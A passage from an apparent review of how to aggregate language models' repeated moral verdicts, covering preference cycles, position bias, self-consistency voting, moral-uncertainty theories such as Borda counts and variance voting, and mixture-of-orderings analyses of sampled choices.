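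GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles most often when the three systems were about equally good. Without ties, the rate of cycles was 0.25% when there were clear gaps between systems and 2.86% when there were none. People also most need a rule for combining verdicts when the options are close, so an average over easy and hard questions will understate how often cycles cause problems.

Nearly all the cycles involved position bias. In the comparison of three similar systems, GPT-4-Turbo had 23 cycles, and in 22 of them at least one of the three preferences changed when the replies swapped places. Averaging over both orders instead of picking one at random reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistent triples, ties included, by 17 to 44%, but it did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo.

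When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, the cycles disappeared, with no three of the 20 systems forming one. But a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus when they used one random presentation order for each comparison instead of averaging several calls over both orders. As with most of Wasson and colleagues' models, the averages were more orderly than the answers that went into them.

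Larger models seem to produce fewer cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers pooled the answers from both presentation orders and estimated the probability that preferences over a random triple of outcomes formed a cycle. That probability fell sharply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest.

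Part of that fall may come from greater confidence, because the measure concerns sampled preferences. Suppose a model ranks three options consistently but follows that ranking only 60% of the time in each pair. If an experimenter draws one answer per pair, the three answers form a cycle 24% of the time. The cycle rate drops to about 5% if the model follows its ranking 95% of the time, and to 1% only if it does so 99% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more decisive, which by itself would reduce such cycles. The outcomes they tested differ far more in value than the nurse's three options do. Most people could easily rank a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike, so a rate below 1% may not hold for hard moral choices.

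Song and colleagues found even less evidence of cycles when ten Llama models chose between gambles. Only one of 300 tests gave substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity, and ten of 300 gave such evidence against a mixture of orderings. None of these 11 failures were in base models. All were in versions tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven were in one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

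Song and colleagues' low failure rate for gambles isn't directly comparable with the 24 failures in 60 among moral choices. A set of five gambles has only 10 triples, while a set of seven principles has 35. Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders before testing and counted a failure only when the evidence was substantial. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately and counted every cycle, however narrow its majorities. These differences in method may explain some or all of the gap between gambles and moral choices.

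Two other studies of moral questions bear on cycles less directly. Chawla and colleagues found that choices in Moral Machine dilemmas violate strong stochastic transitivity even within one wording and presentation order, but such violations can occur without any cycle. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports non-transitive moral preferences in nine models. Its 3,302 dilemmas unfold over five steps, each offering two actions that stand for different values, such as care and fairness.

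In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a cycle among three values has to combine answers to different questions. A model might put care above fairness in one story, fairness above loyalty in another and loyalty above care in a third, with a good reason each time. That would be a problem for anyone who wants one ranking of values for all occasions, but it wouldn't mean that the options in any single dilemma form a cycle, which is what matters for choosing a verdict. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, each of the seven stories in a block stays the same in every pair it appears in, so a cycle there is among fixed options.

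### How people compare

Wasson and colleagues took their design from *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025), a study of human participants. They cite it as evidence that people's moral choices are transitive under suitable models of random choice. They also report that most of the study's participants ranked physical-care violations as the worst and loyalty violations as the least bad, as four of the five language models did on average.

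This makes people look more consistent than the models, but the methods differ. An experimenter can read a model's choice probability from a single prompt, but has to estimate a person's by asking repeatedly and pooling the answers, which can hide inconsistency. It is therefore fairer to compare people with the models' averaged choices, which had no cycles for four of the five models, than with the 60 separate sets, which have no human equivalent.

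People's moral judgments also change with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question. Wasson and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether these effects are larger in language models. The near-complete reversals in the verdicts of Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 would be extreme in a person, but the small changes in those of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek might not be.

### Choices made before any reasoning

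Wasson and colleagues studied the first token of a reply, with reasoning switched off. A hospital that wanted advice for the nurse would more likely let the model reason and then count its verdicts. Those verdicts can differ from first-token ones, and Wasson and colleagues cite research in which models reached different conclusions once they could elaborate.

Cycles were more common with reasoning in the one direct comparison among these studies, although reasoning could make them rarer in principle, since a model that considers all seven principles before it answers may apply the same standard to every pair. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason before judging three similar systems, cycles rose from 23 to 47, and inconsistent triples, including those with ties, rose from 68 to 153. These increases occurred even though the model's preferences depended less on position, with all three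 staying the same after the swap for 301 instructions, up from 217.

Near-ties may explain part of this increase. After written reasoning, a model's probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1. If the two presentation orders give opposite verdicts, their average is almost exactly 50%, and a tiny difference decides which reply counts as the winner. Several such pairs in a triple can easily form a cycle. In that case, the extra cycles would come from averaging the two orders, not from the reasoning itself.

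The first-token results might also fail to carry over because, once a model reasons, its choice rate for a pair is an average over all the chains of reasoning it might write. Averaging gave Gemini a consistent ranking that fitted none of its separate sets, and gave Llama 4 cycles that appeared in none of its own. Averaging over chains could have either effect, so a model's result on the first-token test might reverse after reasoning.

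Testing this would take far more computing than reading first tokens. Wasson and colleagues took one reading for each pair in each presentation order, or 252 per model. Sampling 100 verdicts in place of each reading would take 25,200 runs per model, and the closest pairs would need more samples.

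## What a sample stands for, and which rule that supports

If 45 of 100 sampled verdicts are that the nurse should report the error, that count could mean at least three things. The model may have made 100 fallible attempts at one right answer. It may be about 45% confident that reporting is right. Or it may have learned several moral outlooks from its training text, and 45 of the samples came from outlooks that favour reporting. Each interpretation supports different voting rules and depends on an assumption that the samples alone can't confirm.

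### Samples as attempts at one right answer

The best-known argument for counting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 independent samples are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. Even if each is right only 51% of the time, the majority verdict of about 10,000 samples is right about as often.

With three options, a sample can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose every sample names the right option with probability $q$ and each of the two wrong ones with probability $(1-q)/2$. If $n_a$ of the $n$ samples named option $a$, and $a$ is right, the probability of these votes is

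$$q^{\,n_a}\left(\frac{1-q}{2}\right)^{n-n_a}.$$

This grows with $n_a$ as long as $q$ is above one third, so the plurality winner is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the option that makes the observed votes most probable.

Other assumptions about the errors lead to other rules. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), Peyton Young assumed that every pairwise comparison is right with the same probability, above one half. The most likely ranking is then the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. In the nurse's cyclic profile, reporting (R) beat talking to the colleague (T) by 65 to 35, T beat saying nothing (S) by 75 to 25, and S beat R by 60 to 40. The ranking R, T, S agrees with 180 of these 300 votes, more than any other ranking.

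A hospital that needs only the best option should add up, for each option, the likelihoods of all the rankings that put it first. Young showed that this favours the Borda winner when $p$ is barely above one half. For the nurse, the verdict that the votes support depends on how reliable the model is. T, the Borda winner, is most likely to be the best option if $p$ is below about 50.5%, and R is if $p$ is higher. At 60%, the rate at which the votes match the ranking R, T, S, R is about 58 times as likely as T to be best.

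Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2005) shows that plurality and the Borda count can be maximum-likelihood estimators of a right winner under some pattern of independent errors, but Copeland, minimax and ranked pairs can't. The nurse's case shows why for minimax and ranked pairs, which both pick R from the 100 samples above. Suppose a second batch of 60 samples gives the ranking R, S, T 35 times and S, R, T 25 times. R beats both rivals, so both rules pick it again. But in the pooled samples, S beats R and T by 85 to 75 each, and both rules switch to S. A maximum-likelihood estimate could not switch this way, because independent likelihoods multiply, so an option that is the most likely answer given each batch is also the most likely answer given both.

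### When the most common answer is wrong

These arguments assume that the model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models, both well behind current ones, on questions hard enough to break that assumption. The models answered each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the chance that one sample is right with the chance that the most common answer among 64 samples is right.

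Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. The worst-affected question lost 47 points for Qwen, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70. A large vote almost always picks the model's most probable answer, so it raises accuracy on a question only if that answer is right. For example, if the right answer has a 30% probability and a wrong one has 40%, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a large vote almost never is.

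The headline percentages count every fall in accuracy, however small, even on questions the model almost never got right, so they overstate how often voting did serious damage. But an experimenter who looked only at the averages would not notice any damage.

High agreement between samples did not mean their answer was likely to be right. Where Qwen's samples agreed most, their most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna also tried stopping after eight samples if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise taking a vote of 64. This used fewer samples, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always taking a vote of 64.

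Averaging probabilities would probably have given almost the same results as counting. Even when a Qwen sample's answer differed from the most common one, its final token typically gave that answer at least 700 million times the probability of the next most likely letter. Within a question, correct samples were no more likely than incorrect ones to show high confidence.

The jury argument is safest for moral questions like Scherrer and colleagues' clear scenarios, where most models favoured the commonsense action, but a single sample would usually be enough for those questions. Voting improved some science answers and made others worse, and nobody can check which of these the model's most common answer about the nurse resembles.

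### Steadier verdicts that are no better

If the samples are noisy readings, reducing the noise should help. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind came close to testing this by training Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, to argue well. Given a dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from one assigned ethical theory. It then judged the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. The 156 dilemmas came from four classic novels, and a logic program checked that each one involved two duties that no action could satisfy together.

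The trained model's verdicts became much less sensitive to presentation order. On the 680 ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' survey, swapping the options had reversed 14.3% of the verdicts before training and reversed 6.6% afterwards. Other measures of moral judgment stayed flat or got worse:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reversed by swapping the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
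| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the situation | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Four worked examples in the prompt had an even stronger effect on the untrained model, cutting reversals to 2.1% but raising acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict may take the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt.

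The study covers one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. Language models, not people, scored acceptance of framing, although a larger model from the same family confirmed that it had increased. The benchmarks also contain moral assumptions, such as that each fable has one correct moral. Even so, the result is a clear case of consistency improving without better judgment.

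This matters for the nurse because repeated sampling doesn't change the premises in the prompt. If the prompt calls the colleague's error a harmless slip and the model's verdicts rely on that description, 100 samples may all favor staying silent. Showing the options in both orders would not reveal the problem.

### Sample shares as degrees of belief

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If a model bases its verdict on a particular moral view in 30% of its runs, one could treat it as having a credence of 0.3 in that view. The samples would then supply the credences that a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty starts from.

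One simple approach, called *My Favourite Theory*, is to follow the moral theory in which you have the most credence. Plurality counts verdicts instead of theories. Suppose 40% of the nurse's runs reason from the patient's welfare and recommend R, 30% reason from fairness and recommend T, and 30% reason from loyalty and also recommend T. The favourite theory recommends R, but T wins the plurality vote with 60%. Plurality therefore matches *My Favourite Option*, which picks the act most likely to be right. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option agree if every theory recommends a different act.

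MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that both approaches ignore how much is at stake. Where different theories' assessments are comparable, they would choose the act with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*:

$$EC(a) = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(a),$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $W_i(a)$ is how strongly that theory supports act $a$. Suppose a view with 60% credence scores T at 10 and R at 9, while a view with 40% credence considers any delay dangerous and scores R at 10 and T at −20. R's expected score is 9.4 and T's is −2, so R wins even though the more credible view prefers T.

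MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts, for which expected value is the standard method. In their example, Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat a chicken if chickens are persons, but she doesn't know whether they are. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, she might need to work out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, an implication that MacAskill and his coauthors find bizarre.

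If factual and moral uncertainty deserve the same treatment, as they argue, an experimenter who counts samples doesn't have to sort the runs by cause. One run may recommend T because it assumes that the patient is unharmed, and another because it gives more weight to loyalty.

The mean-probability rule averages each option's chance of being right but leaves out how bad it would be to choose wrongly, so it does not maximise expected choiceworthiness. To include the stakes, the experimenter has to have the model score how good or bad every option is in each sample, and average those scores instead.

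Averaging scores has a problem of its own, which Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate with a firefighting robot. The robot can save one person whom it can see in the room on the right, or break into the room on the left, where there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped. It has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a duty-based one:

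| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Enter the right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because a theory it gives almost no credence uses much larger numbers. Szabo and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the credence-weighted median. Here the median is −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot would go left.

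Sampling would also make the average unstable. If 1% of runs take the duty-based view, there is about a 37% chance that none of 100 samples will take it, and the robot would then go left. In the other 63% of cases, at least one duty-based sample would send it right.

### When moral views have no common scale

Some moral theories only rank acts. *Moral Uncertainty* gives Kant's ethics as a plausible example. In Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but the theory doesn't specify how much worse. Other theories do specify how much worse one act is than another, but nobody knows how to compare those amounts between theories. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it, but there is no obvious way to tell under which theory the choice matters more.

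When moral theories only rank options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treat each theory as a voter, weighted by credence, and defend the Borda count. In *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill says his main reason is *Updating Consistency*, the principle that more credence in a theory should never make the result worse by that theory's own standards.

Instant runoff violates this condition in the nurse's case, because adding samples that rank R last can make R win. If 40 samples rank the options R, T, S, 25 rank them T, R, S and 24 rank them S, T, R, then S drops out first and T beats R by 49 to 40. If the number of S, T, R samples rises from 24 to 35, T drops out first instead, and R beats S by 65 to 35.

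The Borda count can't do this, because every added S, T, R ranking gives two points to S, one to T and none to R, so it can only move the totals in the order the ranking favours. But plurality and mean reciprocal rank also meet the condition, because they too give fixed points for each position. MacAskill says the few other systems that meet it have other problems, and plurality's is that it ignores everything below first place. Updating Consistency also doesn't justify making second place worth exactly half as much as first, and that weighting was enough to decide between R and T in an earlier example.

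Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count seems to bring in information about how much better one option is than another, which a ranking doesn't contain. He prefers a Condorcet method called the *uncovered set*. Roughly, one option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats, and the method keeps every option that nothing covers. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only option kept. In the nurse's cycle, R beats T, but T beats S and R loses to S, so R doesn't cover T. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the method keeps all three options. That accurately describes the conflict but doesn't settle what the hospital should do.

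If theories supply sizes on different scales, the experimenter can rescale them. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, the next chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, rejects the Borda count for this situation and proposes *variance voting*. For each theory, it subtracts the average score $\mu_i$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and then weights by credence:

$$V(a) = \sum_i C_i\,\frac{W_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

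In the robot example, rescaling changes each theory's scores to +1 for its better room and −1 for its worse one, so the robot follows the 99% theory and goes left. Szabo and colleagues would object that some of the differences in size that rescaling removes are real, as when international law prohibits torture whatever the consequences.

Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that My Favourite Theory can recommend a series of choices that has a worse expected result than the opposite choices, according to every theory you find at all credible. The same problem affects all the other methods that avoid comparing theories, including My Favourite Option, the Borda count and variance voting. It matters more for a hospital that consults a model every week than for one that asks a single question.

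### Why sample shares may not measure belief

A more basic objection is that the share of samples may not be a credence at all. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) applied variance voting to simulated agents facing trolley problems. They assumed fixed credences, which could come from the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected, rather than inferring them from the agents' behaviour. They left the question of how an agent could revise its credences from experience to future research.

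Sampled shares also change for reasons unrelated to belief. Lowering the temperature can raise the leading answer's share, and asking for the explanation before the verdict can shift the shares too. An experimenter who treats the shares as credences has to choose one temperature and one prompt as correct, and moral philosophy gives no basis for that choice.

A model's stated percentages are a possible alternative to sample frequencies because the model at least presents them as its confidence, but they have their own distortions, such as clustering at round numbers. Neither measure shows how confident the model ought to be. Voting rules cannot make credences reasonable, and the philosophical arguments for averaging or for the Borda count assume that they already are.

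### Several outlooks in one model

The samples could also disagree because the model draws on different sets of values in different runs. A model learns from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators. Chawla and colleagues argue that the result may be more like a "parliament of thoughts" than one agent with stable preferences. They claim only that the model's choices look as if they came from several consistent preference orderings, not that they have found separate agents inside it.

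They first rejected a simpler explanation, in which the model has one score for each item and adds independent noise to each score in every run. Such choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which sets a minimum rate for choosing the best of three options over the worst. In the Moral Machine task, all seven models fell short of that minimum by more than sampling error allows, even within a single wording and presentation order. Depending on the model, the average shortfall was 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points larger than in data simulated from the simpler explanation.

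A shortfall can occur without a majority cycle, and could even come from a single ranking that the model applies more reliably to some pairs than to others. The paper shows one cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But it doesn't count the cycles, so an experimenter can't use it to estimate how often a Condorcet winner would be missing.

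Next, the researchers fitted a mixture of orderings. Each ordering $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ and gives item $i$ a score $\theta_{ik}$. A further number, $\alpha_k$, is the chance that the model ignores the scores and picks at random. The predicted rate at which the model chooses item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right].$$

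The effective number of orderings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$, summarises the shares $\pi_k$. Two orderings with equal shares count as 2, while shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. The table compares the moral task with two factual ones, in which the models judged which isotope had the longer half-life and which US city had more people.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | City populations |
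|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The highest figures need caution. The fit allowed at most five orderings, so 4.89 is almost the maximum. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five. The calculations also did not converge properly for Qwen 2.5 on the moral task or for Qwen 3.6 on half-lives.

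Ruling out a single ordering with independent noise does not establish that a model has several orderings. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, but the best fit still used a single ordering, so something other than a mixture of orderings must explain the violations.

The factual tasks raise another doubt, because differing values can't explain different answers about a city's population. DeepSeek-R1 14B nevertheless ranked Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its orderings, with a combined share of 41%, and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral task. The statistical method can't make that distinction because both produce several orderings.

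The content of the orderings helps somewhat in judging what a sample stands for. When the researchers fitted the same model to people's Moral Machine choices, the main ordering, with a 59% share, protected children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law. Both are recognisable moral positions, and Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the first. Gemma 3 12B's two main orderings were harder to interpret. Under one of them, pregnant women were spared but children in strollers were sacrificed.

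The researchers also tested the mixture on hidden choices. They held out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been held out once. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with or without random picks. Its largest gains were on the moral task and on half-lives. This makes overfitting an unlikely explanation, but the mixture was compared only with models that have a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like several orderings, and that no evidence independent of the choices confirms that the orderings exist. They suggest checking whether the language models' written reasoning falls into groups that match the orderings.

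### How the two mixture studies fit together

These results seem to contradict those of Wasson and colleagues, who found that only 13 of 60 sets of moral choices fitted a mixture of rankings. Part of the confusion is that the two papers define *random utility model* differently. Chawla and colleagues mean one set of scores with independent noise, whereas Wasson and colleagues mean any mixture of rankings. The broader definition includes the narrower one, because noisy scores produce a ranking in every run, and it also includes the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted.

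A set of choices that fails Wasson and colleagues' test therefore can't exactly match either of the models that Chawla and colleagues compared. But one of those models may still predict the choices much better than the other, which is what Chawla and colleagues examined. Suppose a language model chooses R over T 66% of the time, T over S 75% and S over R 61%. The rates add up to 2.02, just above the limit of 2 for a mixture, so the set fails the test for an exact fit. A mixture that predicts 65, 75 and 60% would still be wrong by no more than one percentage point.

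The studies also had no models in common. Wasson and colleagues read first-token probabilities from widely used systems, while Chawla and colleagues sampled answers from smaller open-weight models and had the reasoning models generate their reasoning first. One study compared seven short stories at a time, and the other compared 50 kinds of pedestrian. Any of these differences could affect how many orderings appear.

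Pooling may matter most. Chawla and colleagues rejected the single ordering within fixed prompts, but they fitted the mixture to choices pooled over four wordings and both presentation orders. In Wasson and colleagues' study, pooling was enough to make the choices of four of the five models fit a mixture. If a model ranks people one way when the athlete comes first and another way when he comes second, the pooled data will contain two orderings that reflect the prompt's layout rather than two moral outlooks. Fitting the mixture separately for each wording and order would show how many orderings remain.

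### Counting outlooks

If a model does have several outlooks, an experimenter should ask each run for a full ranking, because one run is likely to express one outlook, whereas the answers to separate pairwise prompts may mix several. Places below first also matter more in this case. If the samples express different values, T's many second places show that it is an acceptable compromise, which is a reason to use the Borda count or pairwise majorities instead of plurality. If the samples were attempts at one right answer, the same second places might only show that T is a tempting mistake.

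It is less clear how much weight each outlook should get. An outlook's share of the samples depends on the training data and the temperature, and doesn't show how many people hold the view or how good the arguments for it are. In the earlier profile (R, T, S with 40%; S, T, R with 35%; T, R, S with 25%), plurality picks R, and T is the Condorcet winner. With equal weights, plurality produces a three-way tie, but T still beats R and S by two outlooks to one each.

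If every outlook gets equal weight, the result depends on how the experimenter separates the outlooks. If the statistical fit splits the ordering R, T, S into two nearly identical ones, there are four outlooks instead of three, and T ties with R instead of beating it.

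## How often the rules pick different verdicts

The voting rule changed the nurse's verdict in several examples, but the samples were divided in each one. When nearly all samples agree, every common rule picks the same verdict. No published study seems to have counted how often the rules pick different verdicts on real sampled moral verdicts. Indirect evidence suggests that plurality and the Borda count would differ on a few percent of dilemmas when a model answers one prompt repeatedly, and perhaps on more when the prompt varies.

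### When the rules have to agree

Suppose that each sample ranks three options and that a share $p$ of the samples rank reporting the error (R) first. Under the Borda count, R gets two points from each of those samples, so its average score is at least $2p$. A rival does best if it comes second in all of those rankings and first in all the others, for an average of $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$. R must therefore win if $2p > 2 - p$, which means

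$$p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

This limit can't be lowered. If 66 of 100 samples rank the options R, T, S and 34 rank them T, S, R, then R has 132 points and talking to the colleague (T) has 134, so the Borda count picks T even though almost two thirds of the samples put R first. If one sample switches from the second ranking to the first, R wins by 134 to 133.

The same argument works for any rule that gives a fixed number of points for each place. If first place scores 1, second place $w$ and last place 0, R must win once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-w)$.

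| Rule | Share of first places that guarantees a win |
|---|---|
| Plurality, instant runoff | more than 50% |
| Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs | more than 50% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | more than 57% |
| Borda count | more than 67% |
| Approving the top two options equally | none below 100% |

With three options, if more than two thirds of the rankings share a first choice, all of these rules except the last must pick it. The Borda count needs more agreement as the number of options grows. With $m$ options, it is guaranteed to pick the shared first choice if more than $(m-1)/m$ of the rankings agree on it, which is 80% for five options and 86% for seven.

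Mean probability has such a threshold only if the supporting samples are reasonably confident. If each of them gives R a probability of at least 0.9, R's average is at least $0.9p$, so R wins whenever $p$ is above 56%. If they give R a probability only slightly above one half, a few samples that put it near zero can outweigh them. Log-odds averaging has no threshold, because a single sample that gives R a probability close enough to zero can veto it.

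Below these thresholds the rules may still agree, and they often do. Uniformly random rankings of three options are about as divided as samples can be. With many such rankings, an option's number of first places and its Borda score have a correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2$, and the chance that plurality and the Borda count pick different winners is

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{4\pi^2}\left[\arccos^2\frac{\sqrt3}{4} - \arccos^2\left(-\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)\right] \approx 24\%.$$

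### When one scale explains the samples

The rules can also agree on a closely divided question if the division has a simple cause. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) studied how a self-driving car could choose between bad outcomes by consulting a model of people's preferences. Their data came from the Moral Machine website, where about 1.3 million people had made 18 million pairwise choices.

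Their theorem covers two standard single-scale models, in which each ranking comes from one average score per option plus independent noise of equal spread. One model uses bell-curve noise, and the other produces the pairwise choice rates of a Bradley–Terry model. Under both models, the option with the highest average score wins or ties under every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and is monotonic. A rule is monotonic if moving a winner up in some rankings never makes it lose and never turns a losing option into a winner. Plurality, the Borda count, Copeland and minimax all meet these conditions.

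The proof compares pairs of rankings that differ only in the positions of two options. If R has a higher average score than T, any ranking with R above T is at least as probable as the same ranking with R and T swapped. Suppose a rule picked T and not R. Within each pair, we take the surplus rankings with R above T, meaning those left over after matching each swapped ranking with an unswapped one. In each surplus ranking, we raise T to just below R, then lower R to where T started. By monotonicity, R still loses after both moves. But the new profile is the original with R and T swapped, so a rule that treats options alike must now pick R, which is a contradiction.

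Instant runoff isn't monotonic, so this proof does not cover it. It still picks the same winner under both models, because in every round the remaining option with the lowest average score has the fewest first places and is eliminated, so the option with the highest average score wins.

The result also implies that if plurality and the Borda count have clearly different winners in a very large set of rankings, a single scale with equal noise can't have produced those rankings. The nurse's earlier profile (R, T, S from 40 samples; S, T, R from 35; T, R, S from 25) doesn't fit such a scale. R, T, S is more common than T, R, S, which favours R over T, but S, T, R appears 35 times and S, R, T never does, which favours T over R. Under a single scale, both comparisons would have to favour the same option.

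*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) reaches similar conclusions for other definitions of when one option dominates another, including one based on majority preference. Under the usual noise models, these definitions coincide and many well-known rules pick the same option.

The assumption of a single scale is the weak point for sampled moral verdicts. Chawla and colleagues rejected it for all seven models they tested on Moral Machine dilemmas. Without it, the theorem no longer guarantees that the rules agree, though they still can. An experimenter could restore the guarantee by fitting one scale to the samples, as Noothigattu and colleagues did when they merged all the voters' models into one. But the agreement would then come from the fitted model, which might hide a real split like the one in the nurse's profile.

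### How many moral questions are divided

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide the best evidence on how often a model's repeated verdicts differ. Their 2,939 Reddit dilemmas date from January to March 2025. The four models, all now superseded, blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. The temperature was 0.4. For the 200 dilemmas that they ran 15 times, the researchers measured the spread of verdicts by *normalised entropy*:

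$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave verdict $k$. It is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if they divide equally among the five verdicts. A 14 to 1 split gives 0.15, and a 10 to 5 split gives 0.40.

They also ran all 2,939 dilemmas three times. The results put an upper limit on how many dilemmas lack a strong favourite. If a model's most likely verdict has a probability of two thirds or less, all three runs match at most $(2/3)^3 + (1/3)^3 = 1/3$ of the time. At least two thirds of such dilemmas should therefore show a mismatch, so their share of all dilemmas can't be much more than one and a half times the mismatch rate.

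| Model | Mean normalised entropy | Dilemmas where three runs differed | Most that could lack a verdict above two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 20% |

The limits in the last column are inferred from the published rates using the threshold for three options, but the forum has five possible verdicts. With the 80% threshold for five options, the limits rise to about 8% for GPT-4.1 and 28% for DeepSeek.

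A rough estimate from these limits is that plurality and the Borda count would differ on at most about 1.4% of all dilemmas for GPT-4.1 and 5% for DeepSeek. This assumes that they differ on 24% of the dilemmas without a two-thirds favourite, as they do on random rankings. The actual figure could be higher than 24% if the options include an obvious compromise, or lower if one option is plainly bad.

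Sampling at temperature 0.4 makes the models' verdicts more consistent than they would be at the usual setting of 1. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main prompt put the verdict before the explanation, so the effect of temperature on the verdict can be roughly estimated from its effect on a single token. A split of 80 to 20 between two verdicts at temperature 0.4 would be about 64 to 36 at temperature 1, and a split of 95 to 5 would be about 76 to 24. Many dilemmas that seem settled in the table would then fall below the 80% threshold.

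Rewriting a dilemma was also more likely to change the verdict if a model's runs were already divided on it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways, for example by changing a trivial detail, telling the story in the third person or adding that friends had taken the narrator's side. The predicted chance that a rewrite changed the verdict was 15 to 25%, depending on the model, for dilemmas with a normalised entropy near 0.05, and 35 to 55% for those near 0.4. To keep the two measures separate, the researchers also calculated entropy from 14 runs and verdict changes from the remaining one. The correlation between entropy and verdict changes then ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, weaker than the 0.37 to 0.71 in the paper's abstract.

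Rewriting the dilemmas changed 54% of verdicts that blamed no one and 51% of verdicts that blamed everyone, compared with 30% of those that blamed only the narrator and 9% of those that blamed only the other party. Shared blame is a compromise between the two one-sided verdicts, and plurality and the Borda count tend to pick different verdicts when one option is a compromise. The choice of rule may therefore matter most on the same dilemmas where the wording does.

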